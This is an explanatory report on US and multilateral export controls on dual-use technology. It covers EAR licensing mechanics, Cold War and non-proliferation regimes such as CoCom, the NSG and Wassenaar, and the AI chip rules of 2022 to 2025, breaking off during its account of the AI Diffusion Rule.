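# Export controls on dual-use technology, from the Cold War to advanced AI

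## What an export control is and how it works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before transferring certain goods, software or knowledge to a foreign country or person. Most trade needs no licence. Governments require one for weapons, for civilian products that an army or a weapons programme could also use, and for sales to buyers they distrust. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license nuclear technology and reactor equipment, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses most of the rest. BIS writes and applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

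### Dual use

The central category is dual-use technology. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, define a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also has jurisdiction over purely civilian goods and some military goods that do not warrant control under the State Department's rules.

A computer-controlled machine tool can make a pump housing or the frame of a firearm, depending on the file loaded. A thermal camera can help a firefighter find someone in a smoke-filled room or a soldier find someone in a dark field. An AI chip does the same arithmetic whether it is picking products for an online shop or training a model that finds flaws in other people's software. BIS acknowledged this in a rule of November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that one of its licence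 requirements does not apply where the chips run only "commercial recommender systems", programs that rank, filter or suggest products and content. Because the exempt chips are physically identical to the controlled ones, the exemption depends on a report about their use.

An inspector could take an item apart to learn what it can do, but not how the buyer plans to use it. Licensing officials therefore consider the item's performance, which an engineer can measure, along with the destination, the buyer and the declared use, which they mostly have to take from paperwork.

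### From item to licence

An exporter begins by asking whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. It usually is. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version current in August 2026, applies the phrase to everything inside the United States, including goods merely passing through, every item of US origin wherever it now is, and some foreign-made goods. It excludes items that another agency controls exclusively and ordinary printed matter, such as children's picture books. An item that is subject to the EAR may still need no licence, but the exporter has to go on to the next question.

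The exporter checks whether the item appears on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the ECCN for the most capable AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology, the law's word for technical know-how. The entries define items by measurable properties. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that 3A090.a covers chips above set thresholds of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing speed, and of performance density. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99, and exporters can send most EAR99 goods to most places freely.

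Whether an item needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and items under the same ECCN may need a licence for one group but not for another. The most important group for AI is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. According to Legal 500, exports of advanced AI chips to about 45 countries need a licence whoever the buyer is. Five of those countries were added in November 2026.

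Even when the item and destination raise no difficulty, an export may need a licence because of who will receive it (an end-user control) or what it is for (an end-use control), such as work for a foreign military-intelligence service or a supercomputer in China. End-use controls generally depend on the exporter's "knowledge" of the forbidden use. That would reward exporters for not asking, so BIS has begun to presume knowledge. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS presumes that a chip supplier knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot give enough information about its customers. BIS can also tell a company by letter that specified exports now need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and the AI developer Anthropic received one in June 2026 covering two of its models.

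A licence requirement does not amount to a ban. Some transactions qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions attached. For the others the exporter applies, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy that BIS has announced for that kind of case:

- Under a presumption of approval BIS expects to say yes unless it finds a reason to refuse. Most shipments of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates have this treatment.
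- Under case-by-case review BIS weighs each application without a declared leaning. Legal 500 reads this as openness to issuing licences.
- Under a presumption of denial the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal.

A change in review policy can open or close a market without any change to the control list. From 2022, applications to export high-end AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that a licence was required but unlikely to be granted (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. Applicants must show, among other things, that the sale will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese purchaser screens its own customers.

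### Four ways a control reaches past the border

If a control stopped at the first shipment, a buyer in a permitted country could send the goods on to a prohibited one. The EAR therefore treat a shipment from one foreign country to another as a re-export, which needs a licence if a direct export from the United States to the same place would. They also cover a change of user or use within a foreign country, called an "in-country transfer". Foreign products are covered too if controlled American parts make up more than a minimum share of their value. For example, a German machine that sells for $1 million and contains $200,000 of controlled American components has a 20 per cent share. The usual threshold is 25 per cent, so the machine is exempt for most destinations, but it is covered for a short list of embargoed states, including Iran, where the threshold is 10 per cent. For some sensitive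 items BIS has set no minimum, so any amount brings the foreign product under the rules.

The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can apply to a product with no American parts. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. The rule has several versions, each covering a class of products for a class of destinations or buyers. The version for advanced computing covers 3A090 chips bound for anywhere in the world. This version matters a great deal because a foreign factory that makes an American company's AI chips may never ship anything from the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November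 2026 while repealing much of the older rule around it.

The Entity List restricts trade with named buyers. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) traces it to a section of ECRA that authorises a list of foreign persons whom the government judges a threat to national security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to deal with a listed party, often for goods that others in the same country could buy without one. For some listed firms, BIS also applies a special foreign direct product rule, which makes foreign-made goods subject to the EAR because of who is buying them. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) recounts how some firms formed affiliates that were not on the list so they could keep trading, and how BIS responded in September 2025 with a rule extending the restrictions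 to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended that rule in November 2025, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, even though nothing is shipped. A conversation can count as a release, as can letting a visitor look at equipment if doing so reveals the technology. In *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023), John Krige and Mario Daniels date the first attempts to control the knowledge people carry in their heads to the 1940s and say that controlling it became central to American policy in the 1970s.

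Much of this reach beyond the border exists because of foreign availability, which means that the target can obtain a comparable item from elsewhere. A control then denies the target little and mainly loses the seller a sale. Krige and Daniels write that controls work only if every producer of the technology complies. The United States can seek that compliance by agreement, as it did with its Cold War allies through a committee known as CoCom, or by claiming jurisdiction over foreign goods. It does both with some advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made machine that contains any controlled American content and will be used to make advanced chips, unless the country that first exported the machine also controls it. Japan put such machines on its own control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

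A more basic dispute about AI models is whether foreign availability should decide if they are controlled. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. The first restricts a model based on what it adds to the capabilities an adversary can already get. The second restricts any model with a dangerous capability, whatever else is on the market. The first approach spares companies pointless restrictions, but it requires officials to know what every comparable model in the world can do, and it may delay a control until the capability has spread irreversibly.

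### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions keep most scientific exchange outside the system. The first is for "published" technology and software, which is not subject to the EAR. Technology or software is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, such as in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. This exclusion also covers sending a manuscript to a journal's foreign reviewers, if the author intends the paper to become public. The second exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that are intended for publication but not yet published. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share, and whose researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

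The exclusion depends on openness. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result becomes subject to the EAR, even if an identical finding at a university does not. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled technology that somebody supplies to the researchers for their work. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR after publication, as do certain files that a machine tool or 3D printer can turn directly into a firearm, even when they are freely available on the internet. BIS controls these files separately from the general-purpose machine, which has its own list entry.

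### The parts of an AI system that a control can attach to

An AI system offers five places to attach a licence requirement. They differ mainly in what the foreign user ends up holding.

Chips are the simplest items to control because they are physical objects with a measurable speed and a delivery address. Customers who rent compute use chips without possessing them, running programs in somebody else's data centre and receiving only the results. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, since the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The November 2026 rule restricts rented compute largely by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies above a set volume. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear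 statutory authority for every part of the rule.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking its developer. BIS created an ECCN for the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule containing it, and deleted the entry in November 2026. When a customer uses a hosted model, the weights stay with the developer, and the customer sends requests and receives answers over the internet. Whether this counts as an export is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as not being an export. It describes the contrary position in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic as novel.

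Know-how includes chip designs, training methods and the explanations engineers give one another. Much of it falls under ECRA's definition of technology, which covers tangible or intangible information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. A provider that learns a customer has lied can cut off rented compute or a hosted model the same day. It cannot take back weights or know-how once they have been transferred, and a chip installed abroad is not much easier to recover.

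### Two transactions worked through

Suppose that in December 2026 an American company wants to sell AI chips it designed to a data centre in Singapore owned by a company in Shanghai. A factory in Taiwan makes the chips, but they are still subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. They are also fast enough to be classified under ECCN 3A090.a.

Singapore is one of the five countries added on 19 November 2026, so the destination now triggers a licence requirement. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, subject to reporting, but a subsidiary of a Shanghai company is not. Its Chinese ownership also triggers a licence requirement, and did so before Singapore was on any list. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that advanced chips need a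 licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country, wherever the recipient is located. That control dates from November 2023, but according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the industry had come to doubt it after BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce a later rule on AI chips.

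The new data-centre control, which depends on how the chips are used, also applies if the data centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Running only a recommender system would remove that requirement but not the ones based on Singapore and Shanghai. BIS reviews data-centre applications case by case, but the Chinese parent probably makes the sale subject to the stricter review policy for China, and the seller should expect a refusal for a chip faster than the H200 class.

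BIS says the 2023 control would have applied even if a Singaporean firm had owned the data centre and rented more than half of its computing power to the Shanghai company. It also says the control has always covered such arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past ones contestable.

In California, the same company wants a newly hired engineer, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, to read the chip's unpublished design files. The files are technology, so their ECCN has an E in it. When she opens them, the company makes a deemed export to China, even though the files never leave the building. Giving her the password, knowing that it opens the files, would need the same authorisation as giving her the files. Not every export needs a licence, so the company has to check the rule attached to the files' ECCN. If that rule requires a licence for her, the company has to apply before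 she logs in. If she had since become a Canadian citizen, the export would be to Canada. If she had an American green card, she would not be a foreign person, and there would be no export. If the company had already published the designs in an open journal, the controls would not apply to them, and she could read them even in China.

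## From CoCom to Wassenaar: how earlier regimes were built and changed

Governments have built export-control regimes for two purposes. Strategic denial aims to keep a particular rival, or a bloc of rivals, technologically behind. Non-proliferation aims to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to any new holder, including a friendly one. People arguing about AI often conflate the two, because a rule that keeps fast chips out of China and a rule that keeps everyone from getting a model that could help design a pathogen are both export controls. A denial regime succeeds if the rival stays several years behind, so officials can stop controlling older goods as better ones replace them, whereas a non-proliferation regime fails if one more country gets a nuclear weapon, even one with a forty-year-old design.

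### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the West's main instrument of strategic denial in the Cold War. Its members agreed on the framework in November 1949 and began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It had seven members at first, including the United States, Britain and France, and fifteen by 1953, including Japan. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that the members probably never put in writing. CoCom was not based on a treaty, its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions, and it could not punish those that didn't.

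In the early years the allies complied largely because they needed American money. OTA puts US aid to Western Europe in 1949 at almost $6.3 billion, when Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, Washington could cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. It never did, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

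NATO also had a military reason for controls. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) explains that the alliance could not match the Soviet side in troops and conventional weapons, and decided in the early 1950s to rely on better weapons instead. That advantage would last only as long as the Soviet side could not buy the same technology, so the decision committed NATO to denying it access.

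CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Most arguments were about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers and jet engines and sorted them into three grades. Members agreed not to sell goods in the first grade, which were embargoed, without the committee's permission. They could sell goods in the second grade up to a fixed quantity, and goods in the third freely if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

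A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government, which took the case to a weekly meeting in Paris. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member could stop a sale, but members rarely did. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The United States also submitted about half of all requests, since American firms made most of the computers that Eastern buyers wanted. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. Much of the loosening came through these exceptions, as the embargo list hardly changed in length over the same decade.

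CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so the United States could veto other members' sales, but only those they submitted to the committee in Paris. A State Department official told OTA that members had formally overridden a refusal, by declaring a national interest, about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, a government kept an awkward case from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

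American export controls went further than CoCom's. The United States kept a longer list of controlled goods, and in 1962 Congress allowed the government to restrict goods that would add to a hostile country's economic potential, not just its military potential. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the United States was also the only one of CoCom's eventual seventeen members to control re-exports.

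### The China differential

For most of the 1950s the allies restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. They set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, during the Korean War, and the extra restrictions became known as the China differential. In 1954 a British MP asked what the point of them was, since the Soviet Union could buy the same goods and send them on to China. The responsible minister replied that China had been fighting United Nations forces, and that he had no evidence of such re-exports (Hansard, 1954).

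The differential did little to keep the listed goods out of China. A CIA paper written while the differential was in force concluded that it raised costs and caused delays. Western ships could not carry the goods to China, so the goods went overland or through intermediaries, and the Chinese paid a premium.

Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pressed for change, mostly on behalf of their traders, and in May 1957 the committee tried to negotiate a compromise. France proposed ending the differential within a year. The United States offered to free many items if its allies tightened controls on the rest, then backed a compromise that most members accepted but Britain rejected. On 30 May, according to Hansard (1957), the Foreign Secretary told Parliament that Britain would from then on apply the same lists to China and the Soviet bloc, and that he expected most other members to follow. The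 differential ended that year. Although a member could veto a sale that another member had submitted for approval, it could not force that member to keep a rule it had decided to drop.

The economic stakes were modest. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) estimated that relaxing the controls would let China import between $35 million and $190 million more a year from the non-communist world. The lower figure came from savings on transport and premiums, and equalled about 9 per cent of China's recorded imports from those countries in 1956. The higher figure assumed, among other things, that the United States would also relax its own total embargo, but the United States kept it in place.

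### The Bucy report

By the 1970s some American officials and executives thought the lists were aimed at the wrong thing. A task force chaired by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, made the case in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report. Separate panels of engineers, executives and officials had studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all four concluded that knowing how to design and manufacture the products mattered most.

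According to the task force, a country that buys a jet engine can rarely learn how to make the current model by taking it apart, because the hard part is the process details that a company has worked out over years. If the seller builds a factory, trains the staff and answers their questions, the buyer can then make and improve its own engines, and the seller can't take back what it has taught.

The task force ranked seventeen ways of transferring technology by their effectiveness. Complete, ready-to-run factories, joint ventures and licences that included extensive teaching ranked highest. Sales of products without maintenance data ranked near the bottom, level with sales literature and trade exhibits. The task force wanted tight control of the active methods and of "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that enables an otherwise ordinary production line to make a strategic item.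 It wanted to free most finished products from control unless they had direct military significance, judging each by what it could do. It considered buyers' promises about end use close to worthless for protecting know-how. An American official was equally frank about the signed end-use statements that CoCom required, telling OTA that "it makes us feel good".

The Defense Science Board also distinguished between two kinds of American lead. Where both countries were improving the same technology step by step, it said the gap would narrow regardless of controls, and officials should permit a transfer once the buyer would gain little from it. Where the United States had made a conceptual leap, it said officials should withhold all the key elements, since a breakthrough has few practitioners at first and they understand its value. The task force admitted that nobody can predict such leaps.

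Congress endorsed the recommendations in the Export Administration Act of 1979, but the allies were less keen. Several said their laws let them control equipment but not know-how, and European officials doubted that anyone could separate a technology from the product containing it. Washington did not follow the other half of the advice, which was to stop controlling most products. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the Reagan administration widened controls on both finished products and technologies. In 1985 American firms still needed individual licences for about $62 billion of dual-use manufactured goods, around 40 per cent of the country's manufactured exports.

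### The end of CoCom

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 stopped a decade of relaxation in export controls. CoCom's members agreed not to propose further exceptions for the Soviet Union during the occupation. American officials had also found evidence that Soviet forces were using Western dual-use technology, some of it bought legally, and the Reagan administration spent money and political effort on reviving the committee. The administration quarrelled with allies, then came under pressure from American industry, and in 1985 Congress tried to limit the government's power to refuse licences for goods that buyers could get elsewhere. A scandal in 1987 over Japanese and Norwegian machine tools sold illegally to the Soviet navy's suppliers delayed further loosening.

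By the early 1990s, with the Soviet bloc gone, many in the West saw CoCom as a leftover from the Cold War, and its members dissolved it on 31 March 1994. According to The IT Law Wiki, they kept applying its control list until they had a successor regime.

### The nuclear bargain

Non-proliferation controls grew from an exchange with the buyer. CoCom had offered the Soviet Union nothing in return for restraint, and no promise from Moscow would have given it access to the goods on the industrial list. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits the parties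 to help one another obtain it. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires suppliers to control their exports. They may not provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. A group of suppliers called the Zangger Committee began meeting in 1971 to decide which equipment the rule covered. The list it published in 1974 is called the "trigger list" because exporting an item on it triggers the demand for safeguards.

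In May 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which could include countries outside the treaty. Its guidelines, published in 1978, covered technology as well as equipment and urged particular caution over plants that can produce weapons-usable material. The IAEA's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2000), a history written by the group's members, says that the group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, although the guidelines stayed in place.

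The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had bought dual-use goods that the group's guidelines did not cover and used them to build the controlled equipment itself. In 1992 the group therefore adopted a second list, for dual-use items such as machine tools and lasers. The list had 67 categories, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

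The members made two other changes in 1992. They began to require "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, as a condition for supplying anything on the trigger list to a country without nuclear weapons. Before then, a buyer could accept inspections of an imported reactor and keep inspectors out of a plant it had built itself. Members also agreed to tell one another when they refused a dual-use export, and to consult the refusing government before approving the same sale. Otherwise, a buyer refused by a careful supplier could take the order to a less careful one. Each government still decides on its own licences, and the group never votes on a sale.

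In 1994 the suppliers added that they would refuse a transfer unless they were satisfied it was safe, even if the buyer had joined the treaty. Some importing countries saw this as suppliers rewriting the bargain. The IAEA document says in response that members have refused controlled items to few treaty parties, and that nearly all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is the suppliers' own account, but it fits the rules' purpose of keeping peaceful customers buying.

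### Missiles, chemicals and germs

Two more groups extended the approach to other weapons. Seven Western governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones able to carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to these exports whatever the buyer's stated purpose, because a rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can also deliver a warhead. A second category covers components and dual-use materials, which members judge case by case. The regime originally aimed to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1993 the members extended it to missiles for delivering chemical and biological weapons.

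The Australia Group was formed in 1985, after United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran and Western governments found that Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Australia brought the supplier countries together to harmonise their export controls. Some of the chemicals they wanted to control also had civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and dyes, but a single reaction turns it into mustard gas. In the early 1990s the members extended the controls to dangerous pathogens and to equipment such as fermenters, which can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons.

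Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime are informal arrangements whose members agree on lists by consensus and issue their own licences. Separate treaties cover chemical and biological weapons, and they bind far more countries than belong to the groups. No comparable treaty covers missiles, so a country that wants to buy a large rocket cannot gain access by renouncing weapons and accepting inspections.

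### Wassenaar and the 2018 act

The Wassenaar Arrangement, named after a Dutch town, succeeded CoCom and began work in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia. It kept CoCom's practice of maintaining common lists of munitions and dual-use goods, which each government then writes into its own law. Without common lists, exporters would face a different definition of the same machine tool in every country. But the members dropped the weekly review of sales, and with it the veto, and instead exchange reports on exports and refusals. A member may make a sale that another has refused and notify the others afterwards, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires consultation beforehand.

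Wassenaar also has no named adversary. Its stated aim is to prevent destabilising accumulations of arms, so it does not fit comfortably in either family. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, regards it as essentially a voluntary exchange of information. Krige and Daniels, who counted 42 members in 2023, argue that governments with such different aims cannot exert much power over one another's trade. Changes to the lists need consensus, so Russia can block a new entry aimed at its own forces or at China. Members can still control items beyond the common list, as Japan and the Netherlands have done with lithography machines. But when CoCom ended in 1994, its members lost a forum in which one could stop another's sale.

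For two decades after the Cold War, American officials concentrated on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and a few sanctioned states. Congress changed direction in 2018 with ECRA, which required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security but not covered by existing controls, and to control their export. Marks lists AI, robotics and semiconductors among the fields the Trump administration had in mind.

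Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. They must also propose the control to the relevant international regime. If the regime has not adopted it after three years, they may reconsider whether the United States should keep it alone. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational", and in 2022 BIS stopped trying to distinguish between them. The mandate appears intended to control a technology before it reaches the open market, when a control is most likely to work but officials know least about what the technology will be good for.

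### Does control always give way to decontrol?

This history suggests a cycle. Governments impose broad controls in a crisis. The technology then spreads through civilian markets, suppliers outside the regime start to offer it, and companies inside complain that they are losing sales without keeping the technology from anyone. Eventually officials shorten the list to the items they can still keep from target countries.

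There is decent evidence for this in CoCom's first thirty years. A CIA paper from the time of the 1982–83 list review attributes the gradual loosening of controls until 1979 to three causes: Soviet industry could make more of the listed goods, members wanted the trade, and countries outside CoCom had begun supplying the same items. American law loosened too. In 1969 Congress took the word "control" out of the title of the export act and, for the first time, recommended that licensing officials consider foreign availability. The Bucy task force had even treated part of the cycle as good policy, since it wanted officials to allow exports of step-by-step advances once the buyer had nearly caught up.

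The embargo list itself fits less well. In one estimate reproduced by OTA, it grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It then fell from 265 to 170 between March and August 1954. Technology does not spread that fast. The war had ended and relations with Moscow had eased, and European governments used the chance to press for more trade. By July 1958 the list was down to 118 items, but in 1965 it had 161, and it stayed near 150 for the next decade. (A count of items is a crude measure, as one entry can cover a single machine or a whole class of them.)

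Commercial pressure may explain the direction of change in quiet years, but some of the largest changes had little to do with markets and came when governments changed their minds about who was dangerous. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan reversed the trend toward looser controls within months, even though foreign suppliers were still selling. China benefited from the same invasion, because Washington now wanted it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. By 1983, according to Marks, the United States had moved China into the same export-control category as its European allies. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, CoCom halted further relaxation towards China. CoCom itself ended after the Soviet bloc collapsed.

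The nuclear regime, by contrast, became stricter. Suppliers moved from a trigger list in 1974 to broader guidelines in 1978, then to full-scope safeguards and controls on 67 categories of dual-use goods in 1992. Over this period, nuclear know-how was spreading and foreign suppliers were multiplying, which should have led to a shorter list under the cycle hypothesis. The suppliers were almost inactive for thirteen years, but they kept their existing controls.

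One likely reason is that a nuclear exporter could keep most of its customers, because a buyer who accepted inspections got the reactor. A computer company that lost a Soviet order under CoCom could not win it back by arranging inspections. Another likely reason is that the regimes responded differently to new suppliers. If Swedish or Swiss firms could sell a machine that CoCom embargoed, CoCom's members had an argument for dropping the embargo, whereas nuclear suppliers had a reason to recruit any new country that learned to make nuclear equipment. The nuclear suppliers' membership has grown steadily since 1978. A third likely reason is that one more nuclear state might be a catastrophe, while few people thought that of one more Soviet computer.

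Even so, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has relaxed its rules when commercial and strategic interests both favored doing so. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, it exempted India from the full-scope safeguards rule, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The group has still not admitted India. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, India and Pakistan have both been kept out because they have not joined the treaty.

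## Controls on AI chips and computing power, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips used to train and run the most capable AI models. The purpose is strategic denial, as it was under CoCom. BIS has rewritten the rules repeatedly, largely because Chinese companies and their suppliers kept finding lawful ways to get similar computing power. For example, in early 2023 a Chinese developer could buy a version of a banned chip with slower connections to other chips, and by 2025 it could apparently rent the banned chip itself in Malaysia.

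### The rule of October 2022

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered both chips and the means of making them. Controls on chips alone would have encouraged China to make its own with imported machines. Sellers needed a licence to send China any AI chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. They also needed one for many items bound for Chinese supercomputers, or for Chinese factories that could make advanced processors or memory. Because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover those chips.

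BIS said it wanted to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, without undercutting American technological leadership or interfering unduly with trade. It therefore restricted only the fastest chips.

Nvidia could design chips around these limits. Its A100 chip reached both, but within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. The A800 therefore needed no licence. Its slower connection was a modest handicap, though it matters when thousands of chips work on one model.

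### Closing the first gaps in 2023

BIS responded in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density instead. Slowing a chip's connection no longer exempted it from the control, and the A800 needed a licence. BIS also issued *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) at the same time to revise the controls on equipment.

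The revision also extended the licence requirement to about 40 destinations that BIS considered risky, because Chinese buyers could get around a control on shipments to China by purchasing through other countries. Elsewhere, whether a sale needed a licence now depended on where the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur could no longer buy the chips without a licence.

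Most of the industry believed that a company headquartered in China could still legally rent advanced American AI chips from a Malaysian company. The rule restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, it did not expressly state whether that included chips whose computing power a data centre would sell to such an entity. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of America's most advanced AI chips. Smuggling probably accounts for some of those imports, but the rental trade gave data centres in the region an apparently legal reason to buy the chips.

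### Memory and foreign factories

The next two rules concerned AI chips that Chinese companies designed themselves. A fast processor is of limited use if data reaches it slowly, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Two South Korean companies and one American company made nearly all of this memory. In December 2024 BIS added this memory to the control list as ECCN 3A090.c. The same rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), also created two more versions of the foreign direct product rule, aimed at chipmaking equipment from third countries.

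In 2022 BIS had cited military and surveillance uses as the reason for the controls, but by the end of 2024 it was treating China's progress in AI as a danger in itself. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the new aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry, both of which BIS considered substantial risks to national security.

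A Chinese designer with enough memory still needed a manufacturer for the processor, and could hire a factory abroad. The factory knows the chip's design but may have to rely on the customer to say who will use it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out checks for chip factories and for the companies that package and test their output. Factories had to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise, for example because BIS had approved the designer.

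### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, in January 2025, tried to decide how much AI computing power each part of the world could have. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the licence requirement for the fastest chips to every country, then relaxed it to different degrees. (It also put the weights of some models on the control list.)

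Countries fell into three tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could ship chips among those countries with few restrictions. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo faced refusal. Each country in the middle tier, which covered most of the world, had an allowance of 790 million TPP up to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small buyers outside the embargoed countries could each receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, an amount the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Data-centre companies that accepted security conditions could win approval for much more. BIS had begun pre-approving trusted data centres a few months earlier, under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*.

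A national cap on chip imports would have limited how many chips Chinese companies could rent abroad, without anyone having to identify the renters. If Malaysia could import only a fixed number of chips, Chinese companies could rent only a share of them. But the cap would also have restricted Malaysian hospitals and Polish universities, even though their governments had done nothing to provoke it. American chip companies and several partner governments protested.

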